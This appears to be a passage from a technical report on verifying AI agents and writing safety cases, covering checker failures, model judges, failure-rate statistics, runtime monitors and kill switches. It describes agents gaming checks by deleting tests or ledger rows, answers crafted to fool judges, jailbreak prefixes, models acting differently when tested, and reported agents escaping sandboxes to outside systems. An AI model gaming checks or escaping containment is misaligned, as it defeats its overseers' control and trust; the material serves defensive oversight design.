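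This work exposed 47 faults in checkers that had already passed review. After repairs, the checkers accepted none of the 209 broken outputs, so their false-accept rate for these kinds of damage is at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find the faults, so the result mainly shows that they had fixed the faults such damage could reveal.

They then left the checkers unchanged and damaged outputs in a new way, keeping the structure but removing the content. One such output was a contract with every required heading but no text beneath them. The checkers accepted 14 of 60 such outputs (23.3%), including three legal documents that had only headings. The researchers had earlier found and fixed the same fault in the checker for another kind of document, but had not looked for it in the other checkers.

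In the retry example with p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a false-accept rate of 1.8% would make 7% of accepted answers wrong, and a rate of 23.3% would make 51% wrong. Neither rate measures how often the checkers miss mistakes agents actually make, because the damage was artificial. A team that needs that figure has to collect wrong answers from its own agent and run the checker on them.

The count itself can also be misleading. In an early round, the checkers reported that they could not run on 84 of 233 test outputs. Those outputs were excluded from the calculation, and the false-accept rate looked perfect because many of the hard cases were missing. Labels also need checking. The count of 14 was originally 21, but in seven cases the altered output still met the requirement. For instance, one task was to remove fixed waiting times from a set of tests, and deleting the body of every test met that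 requirement.

### Checks that are empty

Many of the faults were cases of what Bhardwaj and colleagues call vacuity, where a check passes when the thing it should examine is missing. One checker required that a ledger's debits equal its credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this.

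Another checker looked for invented legal citations by searching the document for citations to a list of known law reports and verifying each one it found. It skipped invented citations to reports that were not on the list, and it passed any document in which it recognised no citations.

The remedy is to check first that the material exists. The ledger checker now requires all the original transactions to be present, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. The repair agent could pass the check "no test fails" by deleting every test, so the harness should instead require that all the original tests ran and passed.

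In the second class of empty check, which they call self-attestation, the party being checked supplies the answer. For example, their harness recorded which checker had judged each attempt, but it got the checker's identity from the checker itself, so a dishonest checker could have given a false one. In another case, a test of an installation program used a fake installer that always reported success, so the test passed even though many real computers would have refused the installation.

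The harness has to use information that the party being examined cannot control. It should run the repair agent's tests itself, from a copy that the agent cannot change, and ignore any results file the agent has written. Requiring the material to exist does not help here, because nothing is missing. Deliberately broken outputs do not reveal this fault either, since it is in the harness rather than the outputs. Two coding agents found the cases above when Bhardwaj and colleagues had them review the harness's code.

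### Adding a model as a judge

Some requirements, such as that a summary be fair, are hard to express as a fixed test, so developers use a language model as a judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge to a deterministic check cannot raise the false-accept rate if an answer must pass both. The deterministic check alone would also have accepted any wrong answer that passes both. This holds however bad the judge is, even if the answer contains text designed to manipulate it. The false-reject rate can only stay the same or rise. If passing either check were enough, the false-accept rate could only stay the same or rise, and the false-reject rate could only stay the same or fall.

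The theorem concerns the false-accept rate, but adding a judge can still increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example with p = 0.2, suppose the judge rejects half of the wrong answers that pass the first check and 80% of the right ones. Accepted wrong answers fall from 4% to 2% of attempts and accepted right answers fall from 18% to 3.6%, so the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 18% to 36%. An agent that retries until an answer passes would then return wrong answers about twice as often. Among answers that pass the first check, the judge must accept a larger fraction of the right ones than of the wrong ones to reduce the wrong share.

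Judges' measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports one judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. If it were the only check in the retry example, 62% of accepted answers would be wrong. Another model, tested on artificially altered answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At those rates, 12% of accepted answers would be wrong, and the agent would need about 7 attempts on average, compared with about 2 with the first judge.

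An agent may also come across text that a judge tends to accept regardless of content. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which the whole answer was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Both models date from 2024, but the rates show why a judge's error rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not hold for an agent that is trying to pass.

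### Several copies of one model

A team can also have the same model judge an answer several times. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a version called repeated checking with regeneration. One model writes an answer and n copies of a checking model vote on it. If fewer than k approve, the first model writes a new answer and the copies vote again.

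The tests used two prompts. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini answered incorrectly in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, an attacker tried to make a customer-service bot reveal a password and succeeded in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, the failure rate among accepted answers fell to 15.6% on the first prompt and 3.2% on the second.

Watts and Sokol say that acceptance required four approvals, but their figures seem to be for three. Their formula gives the failure rates they report, 15.5% and 2.2%, only if three approvals are enough. If four are required, it gives less than 4% and about 0.35%.

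The formula assumes that checkers are equally likely to approve any bad answer. If so, spending an extra 3.84 times the cost of one unchecked answer divides the failure rate on the first prompt by ten. When Watts and Sokol gave each recorded answer its own approval rate, the extra cost rose to 9.91 times that of an unchecked answer. As the standard gets stricter, bad answers that checkers often approve make up a growing share of the failures, and they are expensive to remove.

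Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall towards zero if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous. If the checkers approve one wrong answer more often than any right one, requiring more approvals will favour the wrong answer. Watts and Sokol's extrapolations to failure rates of one in a trillion rest on 100 recorded answers to one prompt and 50 to the other, which are far too few to rule out such an answer.

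Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how much shared errors reduce the gain when an answer must pass every one of several checks. In his main example, half of the answers are right at the start, and each check passes all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the results differ sharply from those for independent checks:

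| Checks passed | Right, if checks are independent | Right, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check removes the wrong answers that are easy to detect. This checker tends to miss those that remain, so each further check removes a smaller proportion of them. If the checker never detects 10% of the wrong answers, at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, of accepted answers can be right, however many checks the team adds.

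Extra checks can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right if the checker also rejects right answers. In another of Han's examples, a check passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. That share rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty, because few right answers pass that many checks while some wrong ones nearly always do.

Han tested these results only on simulated data, but he describes how to estimate the correlation for a real checker. The team collects its own model's wrong answers and has the checker judge each of them twice. If the checker accepts 30% of them on average, it would accept 9% both times if its verdicts were independent, and about 15% if their correlation were 0.3. However, two verdicts per answer are not enough to determine the ceiling. In Han's simulations, even five were hardly enough to distinguish errors that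 the checker always accepts from errors that it accepts 97% of the time.

If the correlation is high, Han recommends a checker from a different model family or one that uses different evidence, such as the result of running the code. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports using a different family. In its tests of 21 models, those that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

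### Exact checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as the exception to their results because it never accepts an invalid proof, so α = 0 and no accepted answer is wrong, whatever the value of p. In the retry example, ten attempts then give a right answer 86% of the time and no answer 14% of the time. On the harder task, with p = 0.01, these figures are 9% and 91%. The harness can therefore detect the agent's failures on hard tasks and use its fallback.

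An exact checker therefore turns the retry loop into a Las Vegas procedure, and false rejections only delay the answer. That delay can still cause a missed deadline, since a valid proof may take longer to check than the harness allows. Stroebl and colleagues note that a checker might in principle reject every right answer, in which case the loop would never succeed.

The guarantee is only that the program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof checker will accept a proof of this. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The harness must make sure that the agent has proved the required statement without changing it or adding assumptions.

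Test suites are less thorough than proof checkers, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) observes, and can both pass wrong programs and fail right ones. If the repair agent's tests give the same result every time and the agent cannot alter them, they are an exact check of one narrow specification, that the program passes those tests, and the agent is a Las Vegas procedure for that specification. The claim that the repaired program also works on inputs the tests do not cover needs separate evidence.

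## What testing can show about overruns and rare failures

The repair agent's one-in-a-million deadline of 371 steps follows from assumptions about how the agent behaves. A team can also run the finished system many times and count the overruns, meaning the runs that miss their deadline, without a theory of how the system works. But the number of runs limits how low an overrun rate the test can demonstrate, and the result holds only while the system and its inputs stay like those in the test.

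### A record with no overruns

Suppose each run overruns with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs include no overrun is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. So 3,000 clean runs support a rate of at most 0.1%, and supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests for harmful answers, where 299 clean prompts support a rate of at most 1%. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule in 1983.

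If each of the repair agent's steps takes 15 seconds, an average run lasts about 500 seconds, and 3 million runs take 47 years of machine time. A thousand copies running in parallel could finish in 17 days. Running tests in parallel is harder when each one needs a vehicle or a human judge.

The 95% means that if the true overrun rate were above 0.1%, at least 95% of tests with 3,000 runs would show an overrun. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

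A clean record is weak evidence about rates far below its limit. With a 200-step deadline, the repair agent overruns about once in 800,000 runs, so 3,000 runs would be clean 99.6% of the time. But an agent that overruns once in 10,000 runs would also have a clean record 74% of the time. Kaur measures this by comparing the chance of a clean record at a given harm rate with the chance at half that rate. A clean record on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

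### Records with failures, and when to stop

Clopper and Pearson extended these limits in 1934 to records that include failures. If x of n runs fail, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have that probability. Together they form a 95% interval. Someone who needs only an upper limit can use 5% instead of 2.5%. When x is zero, this gives the 3/n rule, while the two-sided interval has an upper end of about 3.7/n.

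| Overruns in 3,000 runs | 95% upper limit alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0 to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.001% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.57% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

One overrun raises the number of runs needed to support a limit of 0.1% on the overrun rate from about 3,000 to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Extending the test in response to overruns makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a team stops after 3,000 runs if there are no overruns, continues to 4,700 if there has been one, and continues to 6,300 if there have been two. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the team has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage, a further 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the third, or 9.4% in all. If it keeps extending the test until the calculated limit is low enough, it will eventually pass with probability 1.

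The ordinary interval assumes the team fixed the number of runs in advance. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) state the same condition for their own certificates in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They say a rule chosen after seeing results, or one that may also pass a record with failures, needs its own calibration. One valid plan divides the 5% between two stages. The team passes the system after 3,700 clean runs, or after 5,600 runs with at most one overrun. Each stage has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose overrun rate is above 0.1%.

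Repairing the system after each failure creates a similar problem. The repaired system is a new one, so the count of runs has to restart. Even then, if a team tests 14 versions, each with a true overrun rate of 0.1%, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 runs without an overrun.

### Rates too low to test

A common target for aircraft systems whose failure would be catastrophic is one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that it takes a great many trials to demonstrate very small failure probabilities.

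The usual reply is that testing does not have to support the whole claim, because a design limit can remove the need to test part of it. If the harness stops the repair agent at 200 steps and restores the previous release, nobody has to test whether the agent runs for longer. A proof can establish that the step counter works, and tests then only need to show how often the harness restores the previous release. A rate of 1 in 100 may be acceptable.

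Prior evidence can also strengthen what a test shows. Suppose reviewers who have studied a system are 90% confident that it has no fault that could cause an overrun, and assume that any such fault would cause one in at least 0.1% of runs. After 3,000 runs without an overrun, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to at most 0.6%. But the test would almost certainly have missed a fault that caused an overrun once in a million runs, so the conclusion depends on the reviewers being right to rule out such rare faults.

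A small test can support a much lower upper limit on an AI's success rate if the task's structure is known. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided a dangerous task into four milestones and started Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times from the beginning of each. All 40 attempts failed. If these had been 40 attempts at the whole task, the upper limit on the success rate would be 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed these results, assuming that an agent must pass all four milestones in order. The upper limit on the success rate for one uninterrupted run is then 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 16,600.

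This large gain assumes that the agent's chance of success at each milestone never exceeds the chance measured there, whatever happened earlier. The 40 attempts did not test this assumption. If a hidden condition, such as a leaked password, is present in 8.8% of cases and decides the outcome at all four milestones, the agent completes the task in 8.8% of cases, and multiplying the four probabilities gives a figure that is too low. The same problem affects redundant safeguards. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) showed that when a system fails only if all its components fail, and those failures may depend on one another in any way, testing each component separately gives no advantage over testing the whole system.

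The limit also changes when an agent can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated from the test record how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%. The number is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. A conclusion drawn from tests without saving may therefore not hold when a harness saves the agent's progress.

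### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who build braking or flight-control software need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest time a program can take on a particular processor. Static analysis calculates an upper bound on this time without running the program. It finds the largest number of times each loop can repeat, uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each short stretch of code, and finds the slowest path through the program.

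The bound can be far above any time seen in practice. Suppose a loop repeats 1,000 times, and each repetition takes 20 processor cycles if its data are in the cache (a small, fast memory) and 200 if they are not. A typical run, with ten cache misses, takes 21,800 cycles. If the analysis cannot rule out a miss on every repetition, its bound is 200,000 cycles. The bound also depends on an accurate model of the hardware, which is hard to obtain for modern processors, especially if several cores share memory.

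Alternatively, an engineer can time many runs, divide them into groups and keep the longest time from each. Extreme-value theory shows that if the distribution of these maxima approaches a fixed shape as the groups grow, that shape belongs to one of three families. The engineer fits one of these to the data and extrapolates. For example, if 1 run in 1,000 takes longer than 50 milliseconds, and that proportion falls tenfold with every further 2 milliseconds, then 1 run in a billion takes longer than 62 milliseconds.

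Engineers disagree about whether the measured runs justify this extrapolation. The standard theory assumes independent runs, but one run can leave data in the cache that speed up the next. Supporters clear the cache between runs, use processors that place data in the cache at random, or apply versions of the theory that allow weak dependence. They also use statistical tests for dependence, but these tests can miss it.

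Independent runs may still be unrepresentative. Suppose an error-handling path takes 200 milliseconds and occurs once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 10,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and the curve fitted to that sample will then give a one-in-a-billion time of only 62 milliseconds. Static analysis would include the path, so some methods measure short stretches of code and combine the measurements using static analysis. The measurements must still include the slowest case for each stretch.

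### Waiting for a shared server

A Transformer language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, because it has a fixed number of layers and a maximum text length. The work per token grows with the length of the text so far, but only up to that maximum. On a machine reserved for one user, an engineer can in principle bound the total running time by multiplying the maximum time per token by the token cap.

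On a shared server, a request may also wait for other people's requests, and no property of the model limits that wait. Suppose requests arrive at random, and the server handles an average of 10 a second, one at a time, with randomly varying service times. In the standard queueing model, the probability that a request takes longer than 5 seconds depends heavily on the load:

| Requests arriving per second | Average time | Longer than 5 seconds |
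|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 1 in 22,000 |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds | 8% |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | eventually almost all |

A test of 3,000 well-spaced requests at the lowest load would probably show no overrun and support an upper limit of 0.1% on the overrun rate. If traffic then rose by less than 20%, the true rate would reach 8%. Closely spaced requests wait in the same queue, so 3,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent trials. A hard time bound requires reserved capacity, or a timer and a fallback that doesn't use the same server.

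### Bounds on harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues apply the same statistics to harmful answers, using Clopper–Pearson intervals to estimate how likely a single prompt is to produce one. They add a method that finds lower bounds on this probability without statistical error. It searches the tree of possible answers, where a branch's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it adds that branch's whole probability to a running total, because every continuation also counts as harmful. The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful answer.

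The search favours branches whose internal state resembles that of known harmful answers. If the resemblance is misleading, the search finds less harm and its lower bound is weaker but still correct. In one test, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered a question about the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a sampling temperature of 1.0, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of about 26 to 28% on their probability, while the search gave lower bounds of 2 or 3 in 100 trillion.

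The true probability could be almost anywhere in that range. The lower bound shows that harm is possible, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which still came from ordinary sampling. A search of the same tree can in principle provide one. If it finds harmless complete answers with a total probability of 90%, the probability of harm is at most 10%. *BEAVER* also computes deterministic bounds. Such methods avoid sampling error, but each result covers only one prompt.

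Importance sampling estimates the probability of rare events by making them more common. The tester draws answers from an altered model that gives more harmful ones, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer with a probability of 0.1 in the altered model and 0.0001 in the original counts as 0.001 of an answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that, for most prompts, estimates from 1,000 such samples were close to estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. This comparison can't check the rarest cases, because if the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer 99% of the time.

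Another approach is to predict how many answers a model will give before its first unsafe one. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use survival analysis, a branch of statistics that can use observations that end before the event occurs. If a prompt produces 500 safe answers before testing stops, the test shows only that the first unsafe answer would come later. Similarly, a run that the harness cuts off at 200 steps shows only that the running time exceeds 200 steps.

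### Certified risk over whole conversations

A user can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model gives dangerous information at some point in such a conversation. They prepared 100 related questions for each of 68 scenarios about cybercrime, chemical weapons and biological weapons. For each scenario and each random method of choosing the sequence of questions, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that probability.

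The table gives the median lower and upper ends across the cybercrime scenarios for two ways of choosing questions. In the first column, the questions were chosen at random, and each had a 20% chance of a "jailbreak" prefix, which is text designed to weaken a model's refusals. In the second, each question was similar to the one before, and the last was close to the harmful target.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Related questions ending near the target |
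|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0.1% to 11% |

The lower bound above 70% for DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence that the model was unsafe under these conditions. The low figures are much weaker evidence of safety, since even 50 harmless conversations leave an upper limit of 7%. The result also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Claude Sonnet 4's risk looks low under the random sequences but several times higher under the related ones, and real users may not follow either pattern.

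The 95% applies to each interval separately. The cybercrime tests alone produced 160 intervals per model, so up to 8 of those could be expected to miss the true value. The intervals also don't account for GPT-4o's mistakes as a checker, which were not measured.

### Predicting a violation during a run

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses test records to decide when to intervene in a run. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another in the recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these cases, so the estimated probability of that change is 17%.

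These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, given its present state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The method can also handle deadlines. For example, if a car must stop within 10 seconds of a yellow light, a countdown starts when the light turns yellow, and the car violates the rule if the countdown reaches zero before it stops.

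Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the system on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest version that stops the agent prevents most unsafe runs, but it also prevents most completions. Warning the agent instead allows far more completions but leaves about one run in seven unsafe, and the agent can ignore the warning.

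In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but it also raised an alarm on every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead. A 0.01-second warning is useless because one check takes about 0.1 seconds. The false-alarm test covered only six scenarios. Even if these were independent trials, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 39%.

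Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would need 530 to about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. A weaker guarantee for driving would need 185 to 1,016. Even then, the estimated probability would only be within 0.1 of the true value, with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 0.9, an error of 0.1 could be the difference between no risk and a 20% risk.

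The guarantee also assumes that the description includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. Suppose ProbGuard recorded only how many tests the repair agent was still failing. With one failing test each, an agent that had misread the code would look the same as one about to finish. The chain would give both the same chance of success, and more runs would not correct this. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results.

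### When use no longer resembles the test

The intervals assume independent trials, but the steps within a run are not independent. Ninety runs of the repair agent contain about 3,000 steps but give only 90 trials of whether a run meets its deadline. If none overruns, the upper limit on the overrun probability is 3.3%, whereas counting each step as a trial would wrongly give 0.1%. Whole runs can also depend on each other, for example if they share a random seed, a cached answer or an unusually lightly loaded server. Spreading the runs over different days and machines helps reveal such effects.

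The mix of tasks can also change. Suppose the agent overruns on 0.01% of ordinary tasks and 5% of unusual ones, and 1% of tasks are unusual. The overall rate is 0.06%, so a claim of at most 0.1% is correct. If unusual tasks become 10% of the total, the rate rises to 0.5%, although the agent has not changed. Reporting each kind of task separately avoids this problem, but the team needs enough runs of each kind and must know which kinds matter.

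A rare kind of input may not appear in the test. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports that an agent at a Vietnamese bank processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Even if the 27 correct cases were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 10.5%, and the errors would be concentrated among customers whose names the rule altered.

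A new model version can change every rate at once. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that applies only to a specific version of an agent within a stated range of uses. If a supplier updates the model every month, a team that relies on 3,000 runs has to repeat them after each update or show why the update could not affect the result. The same applies to a new prompt, tool or decoding setting. Someone has to check for updates, because a model available over the internet can change while its name stays the same.

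If a test on 3,000 random prompts finds no overruns, up to 0.1% of prompts could still cause one, and an attacker who searches for such prompts needs only one. Testing more random prompts is an inefficient way to find them. Kaur compares random testing with a targeted attack that would succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. With these invented rates, a single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to random prompts for judging whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time on both models, a failed attack would give no evidence about which model was being tested.

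Targeted attacks still give evidence only about attacks like those the team tried. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur argues that all the results then depend on one decision by the model, so a thousand further prompts may add almost no information about how it behaves in use.

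## Writing and reviewing the safety case

A safety case states what supports each claim. Three thousand runs without an overrun are not enough to show that an agent overruns less than once in a million runs, and a calculation can show this only if the agent behaves as the calculation assumes. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false. The team then has to answer each defeater, change the system or weaken the claim.

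### The repair agent's top claim

Suppose a company runs the repair agent on one program, with a fixed model version, prompt and set of tools. The current release fails 10 tests, and the company needs a working program within two hours. The top claim of the safety case is that two hours after the run begins, everything the agent has started outside its working copy has stopped, apart from an accepted repair, and the company can still restore the last working release.

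"Everything" includes test processes, tool calls, rented machines and messages, but not accepted repairs, because they are meant to last. The claim would still be true if the agent never repaired anything.

The one-hour deadline considered earlier left room for only 220 steps. Two hours is enough for a cutoff at 400:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Up to 400 steps of at most 15 seconds each | 100 minutes |
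| Shutting down the agent's machine and letting its passwords expire | 2 minutes |
| The harness's own final test of the repair | 3 minutes |
| Restoring the last working release, or switching to a standby copy if that fails | 10 minutes |
| Total | 115 minutes |

In the worst run, the agent seems to succeed on step 400, the final test rejects the repair, and the first attempt to restore the old release fails. Five claims support the top claim.

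### An enforced limit covers every loop

The team lists every path that can lead to another model call, including retries and sub-agents, and identifies the counter that limits each one. It also runs the harness on tasks that always fail and records that the harness stops after step 400.

This evidence covers only the loops the team found. A library update could add retries, or one of the program's own tests could run forever. To cover such cases, a timer on another computer shuts down the agent's whole machine after 100 minutes, whatever is running on it. The counter is still useful because it limits spending and usually ends the run between steps.

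Neither limit applies to work on other people's computers. If the agent can upload code to a shared repository, the upload may start a build on another company's servers, and the build will continue after the agent's machine is off. The team has to block that route or include the longest possible build in the two hours. In this case the machine can connect only to the model service, through the harness.

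### The limit does not need the model's cooperation

The counter and the timer run under an account that the agent cannot use, and the agent's passwords expire unless the harness renews them. The evidence for this is a record of the permissions and of attempts to bypass them.

OpenAI has built a large system on the same principle. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, which the company announced in November 2026 for its research computers. Each job sends its identifier with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because researchers write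 the code for individual jobs and often change it.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's surrounding process may keep running without the model. It also notes that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. In the repair agent's case, a script that deletes files would keep running after the model stopped, so the harness has to shut down the machine as well.

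An agent that breaks out of its machine is a more serious defeater. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached Hugging Face systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone, and reports that teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the research systems. Cutting off the model service would still stop most escaped agents, but it would not stop an agent that found another model to use.

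The company can therefore claim only that the limit holds against this model with these tools. It has to repeat the escape tests for each new model, because a stronger one may find a way around the limit that the current one missed.

### The fallback finishes in its own bounded time

The harness allows 5 minutes for restoring the last working release. If the restore hangs, the harness abandons the attempt and sends users to a standby copy of that release already running on a separate machine. The evidence is a set of timed rehearsals, some with the agent's disk full or its machine unresponsive.

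Both methods fail if the old release no longer works with the company's data. Suppose an accepted repair changes the format in which the program stores orders. The old release may then start on time but be unable to read any order placed since the repair. More rehearsals with last month's data would not reveal this.

The harness should reject any repair that changes stored data and pass it to an engineer. The standby copy can also serve a small share of real users all the time, so a mismatch shows up before anyone needs the fallback. Even so, the team should not multiply the two methods' failure rates, because bad data would make both fail.

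### Accepted changes are rarely wrong

An accepted repair stays in place after the run ends, so the time limit does not protect against a wrong one. The company claims that at most 2% of accepted repairs are wrong, meaning that they break something the tests do not cover. If engineers examine 500 accepted repairs and find 4 wrong ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the proportion of wrong repairs is 1.8%, which is below the claimed 2%.

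But the engineers may miss some errors. The company can estimate how many by planting known faults among the repairs. If the engineers find only 80% of the planted faults, the limit rises from 1.8% to 1.8%/0.8, or about 2.3%, and the claim fails. The company can weaken the claim to 2.5% or examine more repairs. If the engineers examined 1,000 repairs and found 8 wrong, the limit would be 1.4%, or 1.8% after the same correction. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so this correction is uncertain.

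The company might prefer to argue that the agent's repairs are wrong no more often than its engineers' repairs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers often have to argue this way for AI systems because there is no agreed right answer, and that the people or systems used for comparison may never have been certified. A comparison could justify replacing the engineers, but it would not establish the 2%.

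### Someone checks the assumptions while the agent is in use

The harness records the model version, the length of each step, the runs that reach the cutoff and the repairs that engineers later reverse. Each record has a threshold. For example, two cutoffs in 100 runs could raise an alarm. If the true cutoff rate is still at most 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is below 0.5%. The chance of an alarm is 96% if the rate has risen to 5%, but only 26% if it has risen to 1%.

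An alarm also has to lead to action. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a September 2026 incident in which an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

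The company replies that every alarm in this safety case takes effect without human action. If the model version changes or a measurement crosses a threshold, the harness blocks new runs until somebody has reviewed the case. This causes some needless delays. Monitoring also takes computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring requires extra computing equal to an estimated 20% of what the monitored work uses.

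### When a calculation and a test give different figures

With the agent's usual odds, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the agent is unfinished after 400 steps below 3 in 10 million. Suppose the company has also completed 3,000 test runs, none of which reached the cutoff. By the 3/n rule, these runs support an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of reaching the cutoff, over 3,000 times the Hoeffding bound.

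The two figures are consistent, because the test is too small to confirm a rate as low as the calculated one. But the calculation holds only if the agent keeps to its odds after every possible history. Suppose the company is 99% sure of this, and thinks that otherwise about 1 run in 2,000 would reach the cutoff. The overall probability is then at least 0.01 × 1/2,000, or 5 in a million, which is nearly 20 times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from doubt about the assumption, so a sharper inequality would barely reduce it.

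The top claim should rest on the cutoff, because the harness stops the agent at step 400 and restores the old release even if the figure of 3 in 10 million or 0.1% is wrong by a factor of 1,000. A top claim that included the 3 in 10 million figure would be false as soon as the agent met a task it could not do, and one that included the 0.1% figure would need new tests whenever the tasks changed.

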